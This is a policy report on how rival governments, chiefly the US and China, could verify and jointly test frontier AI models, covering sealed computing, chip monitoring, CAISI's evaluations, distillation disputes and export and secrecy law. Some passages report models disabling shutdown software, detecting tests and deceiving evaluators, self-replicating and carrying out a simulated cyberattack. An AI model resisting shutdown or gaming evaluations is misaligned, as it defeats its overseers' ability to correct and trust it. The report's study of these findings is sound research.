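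| Cryptographic proof of a test | Digital fingerprints of the model and the test | Proof that this test on this model gave this score | Research, mostly with small models | The developer uses a different model afterwards |
| Chip and data-center monitoring | Lists of chips, signed replies from them, visits | Where the chips are; whether they could have run a large training job | Visits are possible now; most hardware methods need years of work | Hidden chips; stolen keys; training spread over many sites |
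| Neutral host | A model and a test | An agreed result | Proposal | One side distrusts the staff, the building or the chips |

The sealed environment is the closest counterpart to the shielded cabinet. Some recent AI chips can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer sends the encrypted weights, the tester sends the encrypted questions, and both approve the program that will run. The chip produces a digital signature showing that it has loaded only that program. The tester then receives a score without seeing the weights, and the developer doesn't see the questions.

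OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this with the AI company Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues report that the trial was meant to protect both the model and the test, but used only small models that were not in commercial use. It was a pilot between partners, neither of which had a strong reason to attack the chip, and a small model is much less worth stealing than a leading one.

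*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-equipped state. The state could take as long as it liked in its own laboratory to open the chip or tamper with its power supply. If it extracted the chip's secret key, it could forge the signature that is supposed to prove which program ran.

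A sealed environment also limits what the tester can do. An auditor who finds something odd will want to ask new questions, and each answer that leaves the computer may reveal more about the model. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how many questions the auditor can ask and what kind, just as the designers of an information barrier set the thresholds in advance.

### Proving which model took the test

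A developer that wanted to pass a test could submit a safer model than the one it uses. This is harder if the developer first publishes a digital fingerprint of its model, a short string of characters calculated from the weights. Changing even one number in the weights changes the fingerprint. The testers also publish a fingerprint of their questions. A sealed computer can then recalculate both fingerprints and sign a statement that links them to the score.

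Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, does not depend on a trusted chip. The developer produces a mathematical proof that a model with the published fingerprint gave the stated answers, and the tester can check it without seeing the weights. Researchers have done this with small models, but the proof takes far more computing than the test itself, which makes it impractical for the largest models at present.

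Neither method shows that the developer goes on to use the model with that fingerprint. To confirm this, inspectors would need to check the computers that serve customers or, in a rival's case, its army. Each update also produces a new fingerprint, so an honest developer would have to report every update and perhaps repeat the test.

### Watching the chips

Other proposals check the hardware rather than the model. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, so a government that knows where a rival's chips are and how heavily they are used can estimate whether the rival could be secretly training a new one.

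The simplest method is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras, which would work with today's technology if the host let them in. Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to locate chips from a distance. Servers around the world send the chip a message and time its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometers from the server. The owner reveals only the chip's rough location. But if someone copies the key to another computer, that computer can answer while the real chip is somewhere else.

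*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a check that reveals even less. An auditor sends small computing puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't reply in time, it may be busy with a training run that the company has not reported. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is doing.

If a company declares 1,000 chips idle but secretly uses 50 of them, an auditor who sends puzzles to 50 of the 1,000 at random has about a 93% chance of reaching at least one busy chip. But the auditor can send puzzles only to declared chips, so the check cannot detect extra chips in an undeclared building, just as CORRTEX could not detect an unannounced nuclear test.

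Scher and Thiergart find another method especially promising. Inspectors divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry the text of a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. The inspectors need to see the cables but not the software. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, so a limit that works today may be too loose in a few years.

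They also discuss putting a secure processor next to each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with what the operator says the chip is doing. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. This could answer much more specific questions, but a rival would have to allow a device that can destroy its hardware into its most important data centers. The possibility of a kill switch in a warhead lock made Pakistan suspicious, and this device would openly contain one.

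### A neutral place to run the test

Both sides might accept a test more readily if neither owned the computer used to run it. A neutral country or an international organization could run a secure data center that receives the model from one government and the test questions from the other. The host could also repeat parts of a declared training run to check that the developer had described it honestly. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order."

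The IAEA was to play a similar role in the Trilateral Initiative, and it had decades of experience with nuclear inspections, mostly in states without nuclear weapons. No international body has comparable experience with AI models. A new body would hold some of the most valuable software in the world, so intelligence services, including those of countries outside the agreement, would try hard to break into it.

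Using a neutral building also doesn't settle who makes the chips. American companies design most of the leading ones, and a Chinese developer could reasonably fear that they contain a hidden way to copy its model. Chinese chips would raise the same fear in the United States. The host could run each test on one computer from each country and accept the score only if the two results matched. That would make it much harder for either side to fake a score, but each developer would have to load its model onto a machine its rival had built.

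## Testing AI models with a rival, or without its consent

Two governments can cooperate on testing without loading their models onto a machine the other side built. For example, they could agree on how to measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and each run the test at home. Even this reveals something to the other side. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, compares what a state would risk in several kinds of joint work.

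### What a shared test gives away

Joint safety research could make AI systems more capable everywhere, or strengthen the rival in particular. It could also expose secrets that have little to do with AI, since a joint study of how AI might attack a country's computer networks would require describing those networks. A rival could also use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in software that both sides build.

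Bucknall and colleagues judged how serious each risk is in four areas of work.

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Strengthens the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for verifying claims | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
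| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Evaluations carry more risk than they seem to, because testers look for ways to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found some years ago that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step." This helped testers, and developers later built the same instruction into some of their products. A state that shows a rival how it tests for dangerous abilities may therefore also show the rival how to strengthen them.

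Verification methods are safer to share because they confirm a claim that both sides already know, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and confirming it doesn't improve the model. The two sides might still learn about each other's chips while they design the method, and one of them might add a feature that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

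Protocols are written procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident or a rule for when a developer must add safeguards. They mostly record what everyone in the field already knows, so a rival learns little from helping to write them. The main danger is political, because governments sometimes try to write standards that favor their own companies.

Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave the benefits of each area for others to study, so a government can learn only so much from their ranking. Protocols look low-risk largely because they pass on so little, which may also mean they do little for safety. This objection is weaker for verification, because without trusted methods neither side could check an agreement on dangerous models.

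### Tests that travel as ideas

Ding's distinction between simple and complex safety technology applies fairly well to AI testing. Much of it can be shared as an idea, like the early permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock for nuclear weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and testers in Beijing can download it as easily as testers in Washington. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have published ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack. Someone with the instructions can repeat the test without speaking to its designers.

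A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon is much harder to share, because the questions show which steps experts consider difficult and the answer key shows how to get past them. Graders may also need a specialist to tell them why an answer that looks right would fail in a laboratory. Two rivals could keep their questions secret and still compare how they choose experts and guard against leaks. Bucknall and colleagues recommend starting with less sensitive subjects, such as how often a model gives false or biased answers.

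Sharing a test can also ruin it, unlike sharing a fence or a lock. If a developer trains a model on the questions, a high score may show only that the model has memorized the answers. CAISI, the American testing body, keeps some of its tests private for this reason. If it gave one to a Chinese counterpart, it could no longer be sure that a Chinese model's high score reflected ability. The Chinese side would have the same worry about its own tests. Rivals could more easily exchange tests they no longer rely on, or advice on writing new ones.

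Some writers have looked for a "permissive action link for AI," meaning a safety device that a leading state could give a rival without making the rival stronger. Nothing fits this description well yet. The nearest equivalent would keep people from copying or running a model's weights without authorization.

One simple safeguard would be a rule that two employees must approve any copying of the weights. An official could explain it in a speech, as John McNaughton did with nuclear weapon locks in 1962. A more complex safeguard would encrypt the weights so that they run only on chips holding the right key. Chips supplied by a rival would raise the same worry about a kill switch that Pakistan had. Bucknall and colleagues suggest something in between, a common technical standard for protecting weights. Countries have already agreed on standards for encryption equipment while building their own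 equipment.

None of these locks would help with a model whose weights are already public, or with one that misbehaves while authorized people are using it.

### Joint tests among partners

Governments that trust one another have already run AI tests together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Britain became the network's coordinator when the members changed the name, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

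| Exercise | Models | What the members tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 | General knowledge, invented facts, performance in several languages |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | Whether safeguards hold in ten languages, including Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu |
| July 2025 | Open-weight and closed models | Whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks |

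The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second exercise, which Singapore, Japan and Britain led. The members found that the strength of safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. Human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI models that graded the answers.

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The members were more interested in how to run such tests than in which model scored best. UK AISI describes the aim as building common practices. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

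The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not named as a participant in the other two, although it is still a member. So even a group of friendly governments hasn't kept all its members involved. Joint testing was also easier for them than it would be for rivals, because they had no strong reason to fake their results and any member could repeat another's tests on open-weight models.

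They still had to agree on the details, because small changes in a test can move the score. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a set of instructions recommended by its developer. In early July 2026, CAISI reported a score of 21.4% for the same model on ExploitBench, and a joint report with UK AISI two weeks later gave 24%. Chance or a change in how the testers ran the benchmark could explain some of the difference. But under a treaty limit of 23%, GLM-5.2 would have passed in the first report and failed in the second. Rivals may suspect cheating over a discrepancy that partners can resolve quickly.

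### China's counterpart

China is not among the network's ten members. Its counterpart to the foreign institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing Chinese institutions that represents the country abroad and advises the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

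In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found that, unlike its British and American counterparts, the association did not appear to be set up to test advanced models itself. They think the Chinese government backed it mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. Because the association was a coalition, the government also did not have to choose one institution over the others.

A body like this can discuss definitions and help write a protocol. Shared testing would be harder for it, because somebody has to run the tests, answer questions about them and vouch for the scores. Its member institutions may have the skills, but a foreign government would want to know which of them speaks for China when two results differ.

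### Testing what a rival has published

The United States doesn't need China's permission to test most leading Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights. CAISI had reported on five of these models by August 2026. It tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

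For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on servers it controlled, so Z.ai could not see the questions or change the answers. CAISI also repeated some of Z.ai's published tests and got the same results, which showed that it had set up the model properly.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine tests in five subjects and committed itself to the list in advance. Some of the results, in percent, were:

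| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 (US) | Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 (partly estimated) |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 79 | 63 | 46 |
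| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |

CAISI combined the test results using a method borrowed from school examinations. The method assumes that each model has an ability, that each task has a difficulty, and that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. CAISI reports ability on a scale where a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

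GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)), so if DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI put DeepSeek's lag at eight months because its model scored close to GPT-5, which had come out about that much earlier.

On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, however, which the company chose, its model looked about as capable as American models only two months old. Z.ai likewise claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, at coding. But CAISI found it well behind the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and judged it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

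Chinese developers may have trained on public questions, deliberately or not, which would help explain the large gaps on the two private tests in the table. But DeepSeek also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so some of the difference probably comes from the type of task.

In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. The article did not present this as an answer to CAISI, and both figures may be defensible. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek by 3 points on the mathematics competition and by 34 on PortBench. A test can't show how far apart two models are when both score near 100%.

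CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, so Chinese officials have reason to be skeptical of its findings. They can repeat its public tests but not PortBench, which means the tested country has to take on trust the tests that are hardest for a developer to game. Britain's participation makes the findings a little more credible. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a UK AISI analysis that found open-weight models had narrowed the gap with closed ones in cybersecurity that year. But confirmation from a US ally will still carry less weight with Chinese officials than confirmation from a neutral country would.

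### Ten attempts on a simulated network

The latest of the five reports is UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, but the two institutes published their results on July 23. They probably accessed the model through a hosted service, and how it was hosted limited them to a selection of tests.

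Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the most capable American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

The model succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of anything from about one in 50 to one in three. The network also had no defenders, and its designers had left a way in on purpose. Still, the result shows that the model can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended system on its own, if someone tells it to and gives it a foothold.

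Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests but never refused any of the ten longer ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. Anyone with the weights could train the refusals away, but CAISI did not, so its tests probably understate what a determined user could do.

### What the weights don't show

A tester with the weights can still miss behavior that appears only in particular circumstances. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy, cites an example from the security company CrowdStrike. DeepSeek's R1 model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. An ordinary coding test would not mention those subjects. The House Homeland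 Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

Outsiders also can't learn from the weights what a company tests before release. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of the releases, or 3.6%. Only nine of those 31 had results published by the day of release. SemiAnalysis cautioned that the companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

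Chinese developers can also stop publishing their best models. The House committee believes these developers have given away model weights to win users around the world and are now beginning to charge. If they keep their next models closed, American testers will lose most of what they can now learn without the developers' consent. Washington would then have more reason to offer China something in return for access.

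### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers can do the same with American models whose weights are public. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, given suitable tools, made a working copy of itself in half of its trials, and that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba did so in 90%. But the most capable American models are closed, and their developers restrict access from China.

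For its own comparisons, CAISI tested versions of closed American models that the public can't use. The developers had switched off the outer filters that block dangerous requests so that CAISI could measure what the models could do. A Chinese tester who got an ordinary account would see only the filtered version and could underestimate the model.

Testers can learn about a model through the interface its developer offers to any customer. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing organization with members from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash this way. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that a shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being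 tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

The group did this useful work without special access from DeepSeek. In principle, Fangcun could do the same with an American model. But since September 2026, American companies have had official advice to treat some heavy Chinese use of their models as theft.

### The copying accusations

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a more capable one. Companies normally use it to make smaller versions of their own models. On September 8, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on a huge scale since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies said the companies had evaded access restrictions, probably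 with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless" (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

The agencies are a party to the dispute, but their claim affects testing whether or not every detail is right. An evaluation and a copying campaign can look much alike to the company that receives the requests, because both use automated systems that send difficult questions day and night. For the simulated network, the British and American testers let Kimi K3 use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in each of ten attempts, or up to a billion in total. The agencies accuse the six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens.

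Testers and copiers also want a model's written reasoning. Testers read it to see whether the model has noticed the test or is planning to deceive, while copiers use it to teach another model how to solve hard problems. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that American developers have started to obscure this reasoning. Doing so protects their models from copying but makes deception harder for outsiders to detect.

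Some of the recommended defenses against copying could spoil a test without the tester's knowledge. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes advice to send suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them, and to alter the answers once copying is confirmed. A Chinese safety group caught by these measures would publish results for a model that American customers never use. Chinese officials who know about the advice have reason to distrust any score obtained through an American company's interface, including a favorable one.

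More than a year before these accusations, Bucknall and colleagues rated the danger that a rival would abuse joint evaluations as minimal to moderate. American officials would now probably rate that danger higher for tests in which Chinese staff see a closed American model's full answers. They might still accept a test that reveals only an agreed score, such as one run on a sealed computer. An American team could also run questions supplied by the Chinese side and report the totals, but the Chinese side would then have to trust that team.

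China has its own reason to hesitate, since a Chinese company that let American testers see an unpublished model could be supplying the evidence for a ban. The Just Security essay recommends more testing of Chinese models partly to support restrictions on them, and argues that results produced jointly with allies would be harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. Promising to keep the results confidential might help, but an American testing body that found a serious danger would be under strong pressure to disclose it.

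### What scientists from both countries have endorsed

Scientists have agreed more easily than their governments. American AI safety researchers have written more papers with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country since 2017, by Bucknall and colleagues' count, although most American work in the field has no foreign author.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed several "red lines," including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for research on methods for countries to verify one another's claims about AI safety.

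The Singapore Consensus of May 2025, written by more than 100 researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, set out priorities for safety research. It argued that rivals could share some of this work, such as certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, because it gives nobody much of a competitive advantage. Bucknall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion but were less optimistic about evaluations.

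The agreement is less independent than it looks, because many of the same people took part. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helped lead the Dialogues and the Singapore meeting and is an author of the Bucknall paper. Xue Lan, a prominent figure in CnAISDA, was involved in both meetings. None of them can commit a government. But they have worked together for several years, and in Ding's account such technical contact later makes it possible to share more complicated things.

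American and Chinese researchers could reasonably work together on models that recognize when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing that they were in a test to noticing nearly as often as American ones. The Chinese government's AI safety framework of September 2026 also warns that models may deceive evaluators and hide what they can do. Researchers could use open-weight models to develop ways to detect this, without access to anyone's secrets. Testers in both countries could use a published method, but a developer that wanted to fool inspectors could also train its model to evade it.

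## Export controls and security laws that govern AI testing

American and Chinese researchers could study how models recognize tests without permission from either government, as long as they used open-weight models and published their findings. But much of what testers would like to exchange is unpublished, and both countries regulate what can be sent abroad. If an American AI laboratory and a Chinese research institute wanted to test each other's models and compare methods, the laboratory would have to worry mainly about American law and the institute about Chinese law, because each country's law deals mostly with what its own side sends.

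A lot depends on whether the institute is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a license.

| What they exchange | The laboratory, under US law | The institute, under Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods and open-weight models | Free, even if the institute is listed | Free in practice |
| Unpublished questions and methods | Usually free if the institute is unlisted; license needed if it is listed or if the questions contain controlled weapons knowledge | Usually free; approval needed for "important data" and large sets of personal data |
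| Answers from a closed model over the internet | Unsettled; the government can demand a license by letter | Usually free |
| Unpublished weights | License needed if the institute is listed; otherwise the government can demand one by letter | May need a technology export license |
| Visits to read records and interview staff | License needed to show Chinese visitors some technology | Approval needed for anything sensitive; high risk under secrecy law |

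### What the laboratory may send

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, do not cover published information. If a laboratory posts a test on a public website, a Chinese institute may download it, even if the institute is on the Entity List. The laboratory may also send a draft to Chinese co-authors if they intend to publish it. Fundamental research is also exempt, provided the researchers have not agreed to keep the results secret.

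The most important tests may not qualify for these exclusions. Testers keep many of their questions private and auditors promise confidentiality, and either precaution can bring the work back under the regulations.

Even so, the laboratory could usually send an unpublished test to an ordinary civilian institute without a license, because most such information is not on the department's control list. But an answer key that explains how to produce a dangerous pathogen may be on the list, in which case the laboratory would need a license to send it to any Chinese recipient.

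The rules are much stricter if the institute is on the Entity List. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added Zhipu, which developed GLM-5.2 and now calls itself Z.ai. It added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that March, and linked both to China's military modernization. An American company needs a license to send either of them anything the regulations cover, however harmless, and officials refuse applications by default. CAISI could still test GLM-5.2, because it received the model and sent nothing to Z.ai.

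Under the deemed-export rule, a laboratory can break the law without sending anything abroad, for example by showing controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in California who is not a US permanent resident. A willful violation of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison, which helps explain why company lawyers are cautious.

### Whether an answer is an export

In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the unpublished weights of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as gone, while Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the control on weights as still in the regulations but unenforced. Either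 way, the laboratory does not currently need a license under the rule.

It is unclear whether the laboratory exports anything if it keeps its weights and only lets the Chinese institute send questions. Harvard Law Review argues that it probably doesn't. A user never sees the weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In 2016 the department also explained that potential access to a technology does not count as a release of it.

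The government would probably reply that a user can train a copy on a model's answers, so access gives away the technology. In response, Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. This is a good argument against treating every chat as an export, but it is weaker for a tester who asks millions of difficult questions, because that tester may learn much more than an ordinary customer.

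The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another basis for control, under which a single answer from a model could count as technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. This would rarely affect ordinary users, but someone testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon is trying to get such answers. Under this theory, the most important safety tests would be the most likely to need a license.

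### Eighteen days in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, which went to a smaller group, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model.

According to Reddie, an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the demonstration turned up only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimizing the discovery, but the government did not publish evidence of anything worse.

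The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

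The letter cited two legal provisions. One is a regulation on exports for military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, so it fits poorly with a ban that also covered Britons and Canadians. The other lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This provision fits the ban better, but the government would still have to show that access is an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to.

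Legion, a legal software company, sued on June 23 after its developers in Canada lost access. On June 26 the government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, leaving the legal question unresolved. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks.

The laboratory in the example could therefore see a lawful exchange become unlawful within hours. If the Chinese institute were halfway through a series of tests, it would have to stop, and neither side could invoke an agreed timetable to continue.

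### What happened to the allied testers

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Most of its staff were not US nationals, so the order covered them too. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU lost the offer of access within days of receiving it. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September.

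Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to the British institute first, for reasons unrelated to export law. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first.

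The companies could legally have refused this request, but Anthropic had seen in June that the government could also issue orders by letter. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* makes a similar point about the executive order of June 2, which asks companies to show advanced models to the US government before anyone else. That arrangement is voluntary, but the June letter showed that the government could also order companies to act.

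The British kept some access despite the request. They had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and in October a British minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Still, if a close ally has to negotiate for access that no law forbids, a Chinese institute is unlikely to gain much by showing that its request is legal.

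Institutions sometimes impose restrictions that no government has asked for. After the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the IEEE, an American engineering society, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, after consulting the department. American AI companies that refuse customers in China are also mostly applying their own policies, although the risk of being copied gives them a commercial reason too.

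### What the institute may send

Chinese law restricts ordinary scientific exchange less than its reputation suggests. Under rules that China's internet regulator issued in March 2024, organizations may send data from international academic cooperation abroad without a security review if it contains no personal information and no "important data," meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health. An organization doesn't have to treat its data as important unless officials have told it to or have published a notice. Researchers should therefore be able to send a table of test scores abroad without a review.

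Records of real users' conversations are harder to send. The institute needs a government security assessment before it sends sensitive personal information about 10,000 or more people in a year. It could avoid the assessment by writing artificial conversations for the test.

The institute may also query an American model for its own research. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt research institutions that don't offer generative AI services to the Chinese public.

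Sending unpublished weights or detailed training methods could count as a technology export. Since 2020 the Chinese government's list of restricted technologies has included AI for interacting with people, with speech recognition among the examples, and a broad reading could cover almost any chatbot. The owner of a restricted technology needs provisional approval before starting serious negotiations, so even detailed talks about a test could require approval first. Chinese companies have published the weights of many leading models since then, which suggests that officials have not read the entry so broadly, though they could change their position, as American officials did in June.

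Chinese rules from 2021 create a more specific problem for cyber tests. They forbid anyone to tell foreigners about an undisclosed software flaw, unless the recipient is the company that makes the product. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. If the institute's model found a new flaw in a widely used web browser during a joint test, the institute could tell the browser's maker but not the American laboratory that helped design the test. The two sides could avoid this by using only known flaws, as ExploitBench does, but they would then learn less about whether a model can find new ones.

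### An American auditor in Beijing

An audit is much riskier than an exchange of test scores because an auditor reads records and questions staff. China's Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature widened in 2023, covers obtaining documents and data "related to national security and interests" as well as state secrets. The law doesn't define those interests precisely, so a developer's security plans or its work for the army could easily qualify.

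China's revised state secrets law, which took effect in May 2024, covers secrets in science and technology. It also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets," which are less sensitive than state secrets but could still do harm if leaked. When prosecutors suspect a leak, the secrecy authorities decide whether the information was secret. An employee who answers an auditor's question in good faith may therefore learn only afterwards that the answer was a crime. Giving state secrets to foreigners can bring a life sentence in serious cases.

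In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. The authorities later fined the company about $1.5 million for conducting unapproved surveys. A foreign AI auditor has reason to seek written permission under these laws, but after this case its local staff could reasonably refuse the work even if permission is granted.

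Chinese officials have opened sensitive records to American inspectors when refusing would have done enough economic harm. For more than a decade, China kept American regulators from examining the audit papers of Chinese companies that sold shares in New York, partly on grounds of secrecy. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would have forced about 200 of these companies off American exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading complete audit papers. They could view some personal details but not take them away.

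Audits are therefore sometimes possible despite Chinese secrecy law. The agreement worked because the Chinese government took part, gave the auditors' employees official protection and wanted the companies to keep their access to American investors. A private contract between a laboratory and an institute would lack all three conditions.

### An exemption for safety tests

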